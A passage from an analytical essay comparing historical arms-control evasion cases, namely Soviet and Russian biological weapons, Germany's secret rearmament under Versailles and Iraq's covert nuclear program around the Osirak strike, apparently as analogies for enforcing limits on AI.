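Gorbachev's political position may explain the denials. He was dealing with the end of the Warsaw Pact, German reunification, food shortages in Moscow and republics that wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and he had moved toward the hard-liners, some of whom tried to overthrow him in August 1991. Closing the program would have meant a fight with generals whose support he needed, and admitting to it would have damaged trust in him abroad. Western leaders wanted his cooperation on larger matters and may have been reluctant to embarrass him in public, which would have made their protests much weaker.

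Exposure may still have had some effect. The long-delayed destruction of the stockpiles apparently began around the time Pasechnik left. Fear of what he would tell the British could have sped it up, although the timing may be a coincidence.

### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States pressed Russia harder. According to Leitenberg, it forced Yeltsin to admit publicly that an offensive biological weapons program had existed and had continued until March 1992. Yeltsin could blame a government that no longer existed, which probably made the admission easier for him than it would have been for Gorbachev. In April 1992, Yeltsin signed a decree ordering all such work to stop. He also promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would dismiss the officers who had run the program.

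Yeltsin did not dismiss them, although they had advised him that January to keep the program going. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin believed he could abolish it by decree alone. More people defected from the program that year, and in September the United States and Britain said the work was continuing. That month they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to open the Defense Ministry's biological facilities to visits, a standing access that the Biological Weapons Convention had never provided.

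Western teams entered Biopreparat laboratories in the early 1990s and found facilities built to make weapons from smallpox, plague and anthrax, according to an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. They never got into the three military institutes, which Leitenberg considers partly the West's own mistake. He told Radio Free Europe, in an interview reprinted in The Geopost's *Inside A Secret, Expanding Russian Lab Site With A Bioweapons Legacy* (2024), that the Western side could choose between the three military institutes and four Biopreparat laboratories. It chose Biopreparat because Pasechnik had described it in such detail that inspectors knew exactly where to look. His information therefore led them away from the military institutes, which he knew less about.

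From 1993, Russian negotiators gradually undermined the talks, and the three governments abandoned them in 1996. Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin had lost interest by then, despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

Western funding achieved more than the negotiations did. The United States and the European Union paid to convert the laboratories of Biopreparat and the Agriculture Ministry to civilian work, and the foreign officials and scientists who came with the funding could see the work inside. Leitenberg is satisfied that these laboratories moved to legitimate research and business, and that almost none of their expertise or material reached other countries. Their directors accepted visitors because they needed the income, while the army's institutes had their own funding and could refuse.

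The official history changed again under Vladimir Putin, and Zilinskas writes that senior Russian officials now describe the Soviet program as purely defensive and lawful. In early 2012, Putin included "genetic" weapons in a list of weapons based on new physical principles that Russia should develop. Leitenberg notes that the treaty would forbid such weapons and that, as of 2014, nobody in Moscow had withdrawn or clarified the remark.

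### Russia's military laboratories today

The three institutes that foreigners never inspected are all still operating. They belong to the Defense Ministry's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute and are in Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). In October 2024 the Washington Post published commercial satellite images of the Sergiyev Posad site, which Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* credits to Planet Labs and Maxar. The images showed heavy construction that began soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Lowy Institute article cites the Post's count of ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet of space. Experts who examined the images thought at least four of the buildings looked like laboratories of the highest security level, the kind needed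 for smallpox or Ebola.

Radio Free Europe's Russian service then searched public records for more. In January 2024 the Defense Ministry had released a video of Sergei Shoigu, then the minister, touring the site. The ministry cut the sound for part of the tour, but the footage shows an airlock and a large tank of the sort used to treat contaminated wastewater. A subcontractor's website had photographs of the new buildings, which the company called a "business center". Procurement records show that the institute spent more on laboratory equipment in the last three months of 2021 than in the previous five years combined. In 2022 the government classified such records.

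The spending means that planning for the expansion began before the invasion. *Ужасы нашего городка*, an investigation by the Russian opposition outlet Dossier Center, traces the revival to 2016, when Putin signed a strategy for defending troops and civilians against radiation, chemical and biological threats. Renovations followed at most of the military institutes involved.

Everything visible at Sergiyev Posad is consistent with a defensive laboratory, which would also need airlocks and wastewater tanks. Some of the institute's published papers and patents are harder to explain. They concern turning pathogens into fine aerosols, and a molecular biologist who read them for Radio Free Europe saw no civilian need for this. But a military defense program might make such aerosols to test masks and vaccines. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defense against biological weapons,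 conceded that it is difficult to tell defensive work from illegal work, but said the United States had "massive quantities of high-quality intelligence" that illegal work was going on. Outsiders cannot examine that intelligence.

Russia says the site protects the country. Its commander, Sergey Borisevich, called it the "backbone of the country's biological defense system". But parties to the treaty have agreed to report their biodefense programs to one another each year, and Russia keeps reporting that it has "nothing new to declare", according to *Risky Business*, an article by NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. An innocent program could be secretive too, but the commander has described the laboratory's work in a newspaper, so Russia would lose little by declaring it.

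The US State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025) goes much further than the satellite evidence. It assesses that Russia now has an offensive biological weapons program, in violation of the treaty, and that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It also says that Russia has never mentioned any of its military sites in the yearly declarations and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. The department considers Russia able to produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes, but the public text gives no evidence for this and refers readers to classified material. The two governments held no talks on the subject in 2024, and the United States imposed more sanctions instead.

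Leitenberg has grown more certain. In 2014 he told Congress there was no way of knowing whether the closed institutes still had an offensive program. By late 2024 he believed Russia was "almost certainly" continuing to build biological weapons. He said that about 50 specialists from 11 countries, whom he has met with informally for 25 years, would agree, though two or three would have slight doubts. Their opinion deserves weight, but it isn't independent confirmation, since some of them have worked for the governments making the accusation.

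Moscow denies all this and accuses Washington of the same offense. In June 2026 Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, who commands Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection troops, claimed that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine had worked on components of biological weapons. According to *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, he argued mainly that the germs the laboratories studied did not match Ukraine's health problems. He cited stocks of cholera, tularemia and brucellosis at an institute in Kharkiv. All three occur in nature and public health laboratories routinely keep them, so the stocks are weak evidence of weapons work.

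Rtishchev also relied on documents that Tulsi Gabbard had published that month as the departing US director of national intelligence. According to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the documents describe about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that studied various pathogens, which the treaty allows. Ukraine denies the weapons charge, and the United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about a violation. That November the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for a commission to investigate. Russia could veto any similar proposal about its own laboratories.

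The death of a 28-year-old worker at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia has renewed doubts about Russian openness. She died of pneumonia on October 2, 2026, and early reports cited local officials who said she had been exposed to plague at work. Russian health officials then said that tests had found neither plague nor any other germ connected with her job. Callaway's *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears* reported that more than 200 of her contacts had nevertheless been quarantined, for reasons the officials did not explain. None of them fell ill, according to Fakti.bg's *Pneumonia death in Russia exposes weaknesses in health regulations*, and the World Health Organization found no sign of a spreading infection.

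Nothing in the case points to weapons work, but the institute has military ties. According to UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the Defense Ministry paid for new equipment in one of the institute's laboratories last year. The World Health Organization asked Russia five times for more information about the death, and each time Russian officials repeated that the cause of the pneumonia was unknown.

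## Germany's secret rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement that the Allies dictated to Germany after the First World War, limited German arms. For seven years, Allied officers could go anywhere in the country to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, had willing members and no inspectors. Of the five cases, Versailles most closely resembles a leading coalition imposing limits on AI. The German army still rearmed in secret, largely by moving forbidden work to countries where the inspectors had no right to go.

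### The limits and the inspectors

The treaty allowed Germany an army of 100,000 volunteers, including at most 4,000 officers, in seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. It abolished conscription and dissolved the General Staff, the body that planned Germany's wars. Germany could have no tanks, submarines, chemical weapons or military aircraft, and it could not send its citizens abroad for military training. These limits had no end date. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies, had also wanted to control German military spending, but the final text did not include such controls. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) notes that Germany took advantage of this omission by investing heavily in military research.

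Germany paid for three Allied commissions to supervise its disarmament, one each for the army, the navy and aviation. Article 205 entitled them to go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable, according to the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, part of the US State Department's annotated treaty text. The aviation commission closed in March 1922, though a smaller committee continued until 1926, and the naval commission closed in September 1924. The army commission, called the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, lasted longest, and Tanner counts 33,381 inspections by its officers.

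The inspections led Germany to destroy nearly 6 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 airplanes by the spring of 1922, according to New York Times figures that Tanner cites. But nobody knew how many weapons Germany had started with, because its army had demobilized and disposed of much of its equipment before the inspectors began work. The treaty also failed to define war material, so officers had to decide case by case whether dual-use items such as sporting rifles counted.

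The commission's inspectors got little help. In one plant in Saxony they found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns, and in the autumn of 1924 crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau stoned their vehicles. The commission began paying informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of what they helped find, with money the German government had to advance. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of about 60 million people.

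### A treaty few Germans accepted

Germany had no seat at the peace conference, but its delegation offered to accept the main ideas of the arms limits if Germany could join the League of Nations at once and if other states also gave up conscription within two years. The Allies answered that Germany must "consent unconditionally to disarm in advance" of them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*. They added that German disarmament would be a first step toward a general reduction of armaments, and the treaty contains similar wording. The international conference on that reduction did not open until February 1932. By then Germans could argue, with some justice, that the victors had not kept their side of the bargain.

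Besides limiting Germany's arms, the treaty took an eighth of its territory, a tenth of its population and half of its iron ore supply, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Versailles, Treaty of* (2021). The commission then closed arms factories while demobilized soldiers were looking for work. Many Germans therefore saw cheating on the treaty as patriotic, and regional authorities supported the paramilitary groups that the inspectors were trying to disarm.

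In 1919, the year the treaty was signed, General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, sent the former Turkish minister Enver Pasha to Russia to ask about military cooperation. Enver's plane crash-landed in Lithuania, where the government detained him until a junior German officer broke him out of jail. The historian Ian Johnson, who recounts the episode in *Sowing the Wind* (War on the Rocks), writes that the papers Enver was carrying might have led to calls in Britain and France to occupy Germany.

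The army had good reason to fear an occupation. In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and the threat did a lot to make Germany comply. In 1923 French and Belgian troops marched in over unpaid reparations, and inspections nearly stopped for almost two years. During the occupation the German army ordered 100 aircraft from Fokker, a Dutch manufacturer. The crisis ended before Fokker could deliver them, and the army then needed somewhere to fly planes it was forbidden to own. Seeckt had already been rearming Germany in secret for years, but the occupation probably convinced more people in Berlin that the country needed forbidden weapons.

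### Lipetsk, Kama and The Hague

Germany and Soviet Russia restored normal relations in April 1922, and that summer their armies began secret talks. Seeckt first planned to have German companies make banned weapons in Soviet factories. His staff subsidized the companies from what Johnson calls "black funds", money the army hid from its own government. Military History Now's *Partners in Arms* (2021) reports that more than 250 German firms negotiated contracts with the Red Army. Most of the ventures failed. The largest, an aircraft factory that the Junkers company ran near Moscow, became one of the most productive in the Soviet Union but lost a great deal of money.

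Joint bases worked better than factories. The first was a flying school at Lipetsk, southeast of Moscow. A retired German colonel signed the contract in April 1925, and German pilots trained there from the spring of 1926, with the school disguised as an aircraft-testing institute. By the time the school closed in September 1933, it had trained 120 fighter pilots and more than 300 ground crew. About 140 Germans were there in a typical summer and about 40 in winter. The annual budget peaked at 4 million Reichsmarks in 1929. All seven German aircraft manufacturers secretly sent prototypes for testing, and most of these prototypes violated the treaty.

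The tank school, code-named Kama, was near Kazan, about 800 kilometers east of Moscow. It took longer to set up, and it trained tank commanders from 1929 to 1933. Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. sent engineers to test new designs alongside the officers who were working out how to use them. In 1930 Krupp and Rheinmetall built only four of one experimental tank, which they called a *Leichttraktor*, or light tractor. At two other sites, German and Soviet scientists experimented with poison gas. According to Johnson, the results convinced German commanders that gas would not suit the mobile warfare they were planning.

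The navy kept its submarine designers working through a Dutch firm, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). German shipyards founded IvS in July 1922, the navy funded it, and it operated from The Hague from 1925. IvS sold submarine designs to foreign governments, so foreign customers paid for much of the German engineers' practice. One of these submarines, completed in Cádiz, Spain, around 1930 and later sold to Turkey, was the prototype for the German Type IA. Other IvS designs led to the Type II and the Type VII, which became the most common German submarine of the Second World War. Some of this work may have technically complied with the treaty, because the submarines belonged to other countries.

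The Soviet Union had not signed the Treaty of Versailles and had its own reasons to want it overturned. One was Poland, which held former German territory and had defeated the Red Army in 1920. Leon Trotsky, who headed the Red Army, wrote that Poland could be "a bridge between Germany and us, or a barrier". Soviet leaders also thought their government could not survive without help from the industrial economies of the West. They hoped to get cheaper weapons factories, German technology and hundreds of trained engineers. When the Germans at Lipetsk shared less than the Soviet air force wanted, it stole their blueprints. A Red Army officer reported that work at Kama had led to the redesign of most Soviet armored vehicles.

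More inspections could not solve the problem that Soviet help created for the Allied inspectors. Sending Germans abroad for military training broke the treaty, but the inspectors had a right of entry only in Germany, and the Soviet Union had never agreed to admit them.

### The disclosures of December 1926

The Allies had known for years that Germany was cheating at home. TIME reported that they did not believe Germany had carried out the disarmament clauses and had issued a near-ultimatum giving it 30 days to submit to Allied military control. The general inspection that followed the Ruhr crisis took five months and more than 2,000 visits. Inspectors found that Germany had complied in 95 percent of cases, but the Allies considered the remaining 5 percent serious enough to postpone withdrawing troops from the Rhineland. That level of compliance was a real achievement, though the figure covers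 only what the inspectors could check inside Germany.

The Soviet connection became public because the owner of Junkers, who had lost a fortune on the failed aircraft factory, leaked details to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. On December 3, 1926, the Manchester Guardian ran a seven-line headline about "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany!" The government fell in a vote of no confidence. Johnson describes it as largely ignorant of what the army was doing in the Soviet Union. That may be generous, since ministers had a strong motive to deny knowing.

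On December 12, nine days after the headline, the Allies signed a protocol with Germany agreeing to withdraw the control commission on January 31, 1927. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, the two sides had settled over half of the more than one hundred disputes open in mid-1925, and they left the questions of fortifications and war material to diplomats. In its final report that January, the commission concluded that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming".

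The Allies withdrew the inspectors anyway because they wanted better relations with Germany more than they wanted the remaining 5 percent. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements of 1925 and joined the League in September 1926. Brigadier Morgan, a British member of the commission, said the Allies ended inspections despite known violations in return for the Locarno agreements. The commission was also supposed to be temporary. Britain and the United States had insisted on a time limit at the peace conference, and France had accepted one in exchange for giving the League a lasting right to investigate.

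The Allies had disagreed about enforcement for years. The United States never sent officers to the commission because the Senate had rejected the treaty. French officers took the American posts and gained a controlling influence over the commission, which annoyed the British. In 1923 the Allies changed the commission's voting rule from majority to unanimity, and British officers used their new veto to slow its work. Johnson argues that British leaders sympathized with Germany and that British and American companies wanted to do business there. France was more willing to act but could not act alone.

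The League never used its right of investigation against Germany. Its Council could order an inquiry by majority vote, and in 1925 it gave future investigators extensive powers of entry and search. But Germany did not give the assurance of cooperation that the Council asked for, and after joining the League it had a seat on the Council. The only case the Council took up concerned Hungary, after Austrian customs officers seized five railway cars of machine-gun parts in January 1928. The Council never established where the parts were going.

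The secret work in the Soviet Union grew after the newspapers exposed it. The army gave up on most of the factories and put more effort into the bases, greatly expanding the flying school at Lipetsk in 1927. The exposure had brought down a government but did the army little harm, and the generals could reasonably conclude that the Allies would not invade Germany over the school.

### How much the secret work contributed

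Germany had less need for secrecy as the danger of invasion faded. The last occupying troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, and in December 1932 the other powers at the disarmament conference accepted Germany's claim to equal status. Adolf Hitler took power the following month. The schools at Lipetsk and Kama closed in 1933, partly because Hitler was hostile to the Soviet Union and partly because he saw no further need for secrecy.

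On March 16, 1935, Hitler's government announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions. The League Council condemned the announcement and did nothing else. In June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent the size of the Royal Navy, which made the naval limits in the Treaty of Versailles obsolete.

Johnson makes the strongest claim for the secret work, writing in *War on the Rocks* that Hitler could not have launched his wars of conquest without the technical results of the Soviet partnership. A University of Notre Dame article on his research, *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance that laid groundwork*, claims more narrowly that Germany could not otherwise have built thousands of advanced planes and tanks in six years. The best evidence for both claims is that people and designs carried over from the secret programs. Johnson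 traces the Panzer I through Panzer IV, which made up most of German wartime tank production, to engineers who had worked at Kazan, and veterans of Lipetsk became instructors when Germany formed its new air force in 1935. He adds that testing a few prototypes in secret let Germany keep up with other armies at a fraction of their cost.

Tanner puts more emphasis on what happened inside Germany. He traces the serious violations to the survival of the General Staff, which the treaty had dissolved but which kept planning under another name. Seeckt trained the small legal army as an elite that could lead a much larger one. None of this required a base in the Soviet Union. On this view, Germany's most valuable secret was a group of officers, who would have been much harder for inspectors to count than guns.

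The narrower version of Johnson's claim is more plausible, because a school that trained 120 fighter pilots in seven years could supply an air force with instructors but not with all its pilots. Conscripts, money and factory output came after 1933, when the government was making less effort to hide them. German companies had also been allowed to build civilian aircraft since 1922, so the country would have had aircraft designers even without Lipetsk. The secret work probably saved Germany several years of learning, and those years mattered because its opponents were slow to respond. Johnson thinks Western leaders badly underestimated German military technology in the crises of the late 1930s because they had not understood how much the army had learned in the Soviet Union.

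## Iraq's nuclear program before and after the 1981 Osirak strike

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons work at home, some of it at a site that inspectors regularly visited, whereas Germany had moved forbidden work abroad because Allied inspectors could enter any building in the country. Iraq's secret program grew after June 7, 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor that Iraq was building openly and under safeguards. The raid is the best historical test of whether open force drives a weapons program into secrecy, but the result depends on what Iraq was already doing, and witnesses disagree about that.

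### A reactor in plain sight

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq joined in 1969, recognizes five nuclear-armed states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on its nuclear material. Members may still build civilian reactors, which give their scientists experience that would also help them build a bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Iraq began considering nuclear weapons as early as 1971 because it feared an Israeli arsenal.

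Around the end of 1974, Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a research reactor that was much less suited to making plutonium. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". The reactor was supposed to be for peaceful use, and the Israeli government had good reason to take his statement seriously.

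Israel first tried to stop the program secretly. In April 1979, its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse, damaging the cores meant for Iraq, and they may have killed three engineers working for the Iraqi program. Two years later, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Israel acknowledged the raid in less than a day, according to The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears, intel*. Prime Minister Menachem Begin then declared that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it. Because Iraq faced both an attack and a public promise of more, there is no way to tell how it would have reacted to the promise alone.

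### Whether Osirak could have produced a bomb

The CIA estimated that the Osirak reactor could have made about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, while Iraq put the figure at 2, France at 4 and Israel at about 8. A bomb needs several kilograms. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years of production for a single warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

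Reiter argues that Iraq could not have evaded the French technicians and IAEA inspectors at Osirak. The technicians were at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports, and the inspectors would have come every two to four weeks. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research. France supplied the fuel, so it would have noticed and could then have stopped the deliveries.

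This argument about the reactor is strong, but it relies on France being willing to lose a customer. France had refused to sell Iraq the more dangerous type of reactor. It had also tried to switch Iraq to a fuel unusable in a bomb, but Iraq objected, and in 1980 France sent about 12 kilograms of weapon-usable uranium. Later that year, after an Iranian air raid, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the building was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

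Iraq may never have intended to make its bomb material at Osirak. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, says recent evidence confirms that Iraq meant to use the reactor to teach its scientists skills they would need if the country later acquired a better reactor without safeguards. If so, Israel destroyed a training site for a possible weapons program, which was a real danger but a more distant one than Begin described.

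### How the strike changed the program

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), a history of the program based on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the 1981 attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Before then, Iraqi leaders wanted the option of a bomb but had not organized anyone to build one. The article calls this earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife).

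The timing fits her argument closely. In a 2010 article that the New Statesman quotes, she says a well-funded clandestine program with its own organization and staff began in September 1981. That month Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Jafar eventually ran the program.

Jafar and other scientists recalled Saddam saying after the raid that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with", and that it would build a weapon in secret. They published these recollections decades later, when they had a motive to blame Israel because they had worked on a bomb. But an Iraqi government record made four months after the raid, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981), also covers his reasons for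 seeking nuclear weapons and his explanation of why he had expected the attack.

According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. His sources are Jafar's memoir and an interview with Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who left Iraq and became a well-known critic of Saddam. Hamza is an unreliable source. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, came to think that he exaggerated his experience. Hamza's numbers also vary. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* cites him as saying that the program had 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years of the strike. It is also unclear whether the dollar figures are yearly budgets or totals, so they may cover quite different lengths of time. The program certainly became much larger, but these figures are too unreliable to show by how much.

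Saddam had Iran in mind as well as Israel. Reiter says that the Iranian revolution of 1979 had already increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, and that Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build one that December. If he did, the strike intensified an existing weapons program. But Reiter's source for the order is again Hamza, and another Iraqi nuclear scientist, Imad Khadduri, contradicts him. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, Khadduri says he was certain that the work before 1981 had no military purpose, and that the strike made him and his colleagues angry enough to work on a bomb. Reiter thinks Khadduri probably overstates the change, and Saddam's 1975 boast is a good reason to agree.

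Braut-Hegghammer's version falls between these accounts and explains the most. It allows for Saddam's early ambition and also explains why the program gained its organization, money and leading physicist within a few months of the attack. The war with Iran, which began in September 1980, could explain some of the spending, but it explains that timing less easily.

### The case that the strike bought time

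On August 17, 1981, the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had temporarily set back the Iraqi program but might have "heightened Iraq's interest" in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). The CIA judged in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the damage was a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

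Israel claimed that the strike had set Iraq's nuclear program back by at least a decade, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, an article prompted by the American and Israeli raids on Iran. The benefit looked larger after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and an American-led coalition drove it out in early 1991. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued that the strike kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb in time for that war. Iraq's defeat led to sanctions and inspections that kept him from ever getting one.

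Reiter considers a 2004 article by Jeremy Tamsett the best defense of this view. Tamsett argued that losing Osirak forced Iraq to rely on uranium enrichment, which proved very difficult, and that without the raid Iraq could have spent the same money on secret reactors. Reiter replies that Tamsett put Osirak's potential output at 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's own estimate. He adds that Iraq planned a secret reactor in 1985, probably because it had lost Osirak, but never got beyond theoretical studies. By 1991 Iraq's scientists had also not solved several weapon design problems, which would have delayed them whether they used plutonium or uranium.

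Reiter argues convincingly that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even if Israel had not bombed Osirak. He concedes that successful inspections there might eventually have pushed Iraq into secret work without the raid, but answers that the raid did the same, probably sooner. If so, part of the strike's effect was to make the secret work start earlier, and Saddam might have hidden a program from inspectors in the late 1980s even without the raid.

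If the raid delayed Iraq's program, the delay was useful mainly because Saddam then invaded Kuwait. Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq would have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and Albright estimated that it would have enough for two by 1995. If the coalition had not gone to war, Iraq would still have got a bomb, and inspectors would not have known about it.

In the policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a strike's effect depends on how developed the country's nuclear industry is. A country with very little may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that can already make bomb material may speed up. Countries in between could do either. Iraq in 1981 had two small research reactors and not much else, so by her scheme one might have expected it to give up. She also counts only three attacks of this limited kind, too few to establish a pattern: Allied sabotage of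 a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Osirak, and Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria.

### Undeclared work beside inspected buildings

After the raid, Saddam could have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jafar persuaded him to stay, reportedly with the words "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Leaving would have revealed his intentions. By staying, Iraq could let IAEA inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and it encouraged foreigners to believe that its nuclear ambitions had ended with the raid.

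Iraq also prepared for another raid. Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, writes that the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their facilities, and to construct buildings they could repair quickly after a bombing. Dispersal and quick repair only make sense for a government that expects bombs, while disguise would also be needed for ordinary treaty cheating. This is some of the better evidence that the strike affected how Iraq hid its work as well as how much work it did.

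Iraq bought sensitive equipment from companies in West Germany, Japan and elsewhere. It had declared uranium under IAEA supervision. In the 1980s it also built up a covert supply from its own mines and from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, and the inspectors' accounts could balance without including it.

Those inspectors checked the declared reactor fuel about twice a year at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research center near Baghdad where Osirak had stood. Weapons scientists worked in other buildings there. Because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in those buildings, inspectors had no routine right to enter them. The IAEA could in principle request a special inspection, but it had never done so at an undeclared site, and it had no specific evidence to justify one in Iraq.

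The IAEA kept reporting, correctly, that the declared material was where Iraq said it was, but governments tended to take this as assurance that Iraq had no weapons program. The inspectors' one outright miss inside the safeguarded area was that Iraqi scientists had secretly used a Soviet-supplied reactor to make a few grams of plutonium, a tiny fraction of what a bomb needs. The main failure was that nobody had asked the inspectors to look for a second program.

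### What inspectors found after the 1991 war

When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, ten years after the raid on the visible reactor at Osirak, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later identified more than twenty that had belonged to the program, according to the US Air Force's official survey of the air war. Pilots had complete control of the sky but did not know where most of the program was.

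The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and let inspectors destroy them. Its first declarations, in April 1991, left out the secret nuclear work. That June, an IAEA team led by David Kay followed intelligence tips to a military base near Fallujah. Soldiers refused to let the team in, and trucks carrying equipment drove out the back. The inspectors chased and photographed the trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July, Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium but insisted the purpose was peaceful. In September, another team seized documents in Baghdad that described work on a bomb design, and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days to try to get the papers back.

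Safeguards inspectors had never had powers like these, and Iraq had accepted them only because it had lost a war. The coalition could also threaten to resume bombing when Iraq obstructed the teams. Even so, the inspectors needed intelligence to know which sites to inspect. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last weapons-usable uranium from Iraq and destroyed the main facilities it knew about.

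### Hussein Kamel's defection

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to tell the UN everything and tried to disclose the information first. Officials took inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm outside Baghdad and showed them boxes containing hundreds of thousands of pages of weapons documents. They claimed that Kamel had hidden the papers without their knowledge, but few inspectors believed them.

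Iraq then admitted to a crash program it had begun after invading Kuwait. Its scientists had planned to seize safeguarded reactor fuel and turn it into a single bomb before the inspectors' next visits could stop them. Some UN inspectors thought Iraq might have managed this by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because so much engineering remained unfinished. Iraq also admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, which it had denied throughout four years of inspections.

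Much of the information came from the Iraqi government, which feared what Kamel would reveal, rather than from Kamel himself. Gorbachev had been able to deny what Pasechnik revealed about Biopreparat, but Iraq had inspectors in the country and badly wanted sanctions lifted, so it had much more to lose by denying.

Kamel also told UN officials that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons after the war, and that none remained. The officials kept this part of his account confidential, and it received little attention until 2003. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

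### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA had started to rethink safeguards well before Kamel left. In 1992 its governing board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, and in May 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement. More than 140 states have since brought it into force.

A state with only the older agreement mainly reports its nuclear material. Under the protocol, it must also describe its uranium mines, research on producing nuclear material, factories that make certain sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any building on the site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material. At Tuwaitha in the 1980s, these powers would have let inspectors enter the neighboring laboratories.

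The protocol would have done less to reveal the buildings that Iraq put elsewhere. Inspectors can request access to other locations to resolve a question, and can take environmental samples there, but they need a reason to name a particular place and cannot search a country at will. The protocol does make a false declaration easier to catch, because the state has to invent a consistent story about its mines, imports, factories and research, and any other government can give the IAEA information that contradicts it.

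### The false alarm of 2003

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and overestimated it a decade later. Inspectors left the country in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and could not return for four years. In an October 2002 estimate, the agencies concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could have a bomb before the end of the decade. President George W. Bush told the public that month that "Iraq is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". Later findings disproved this, as the Sun Journal reported.

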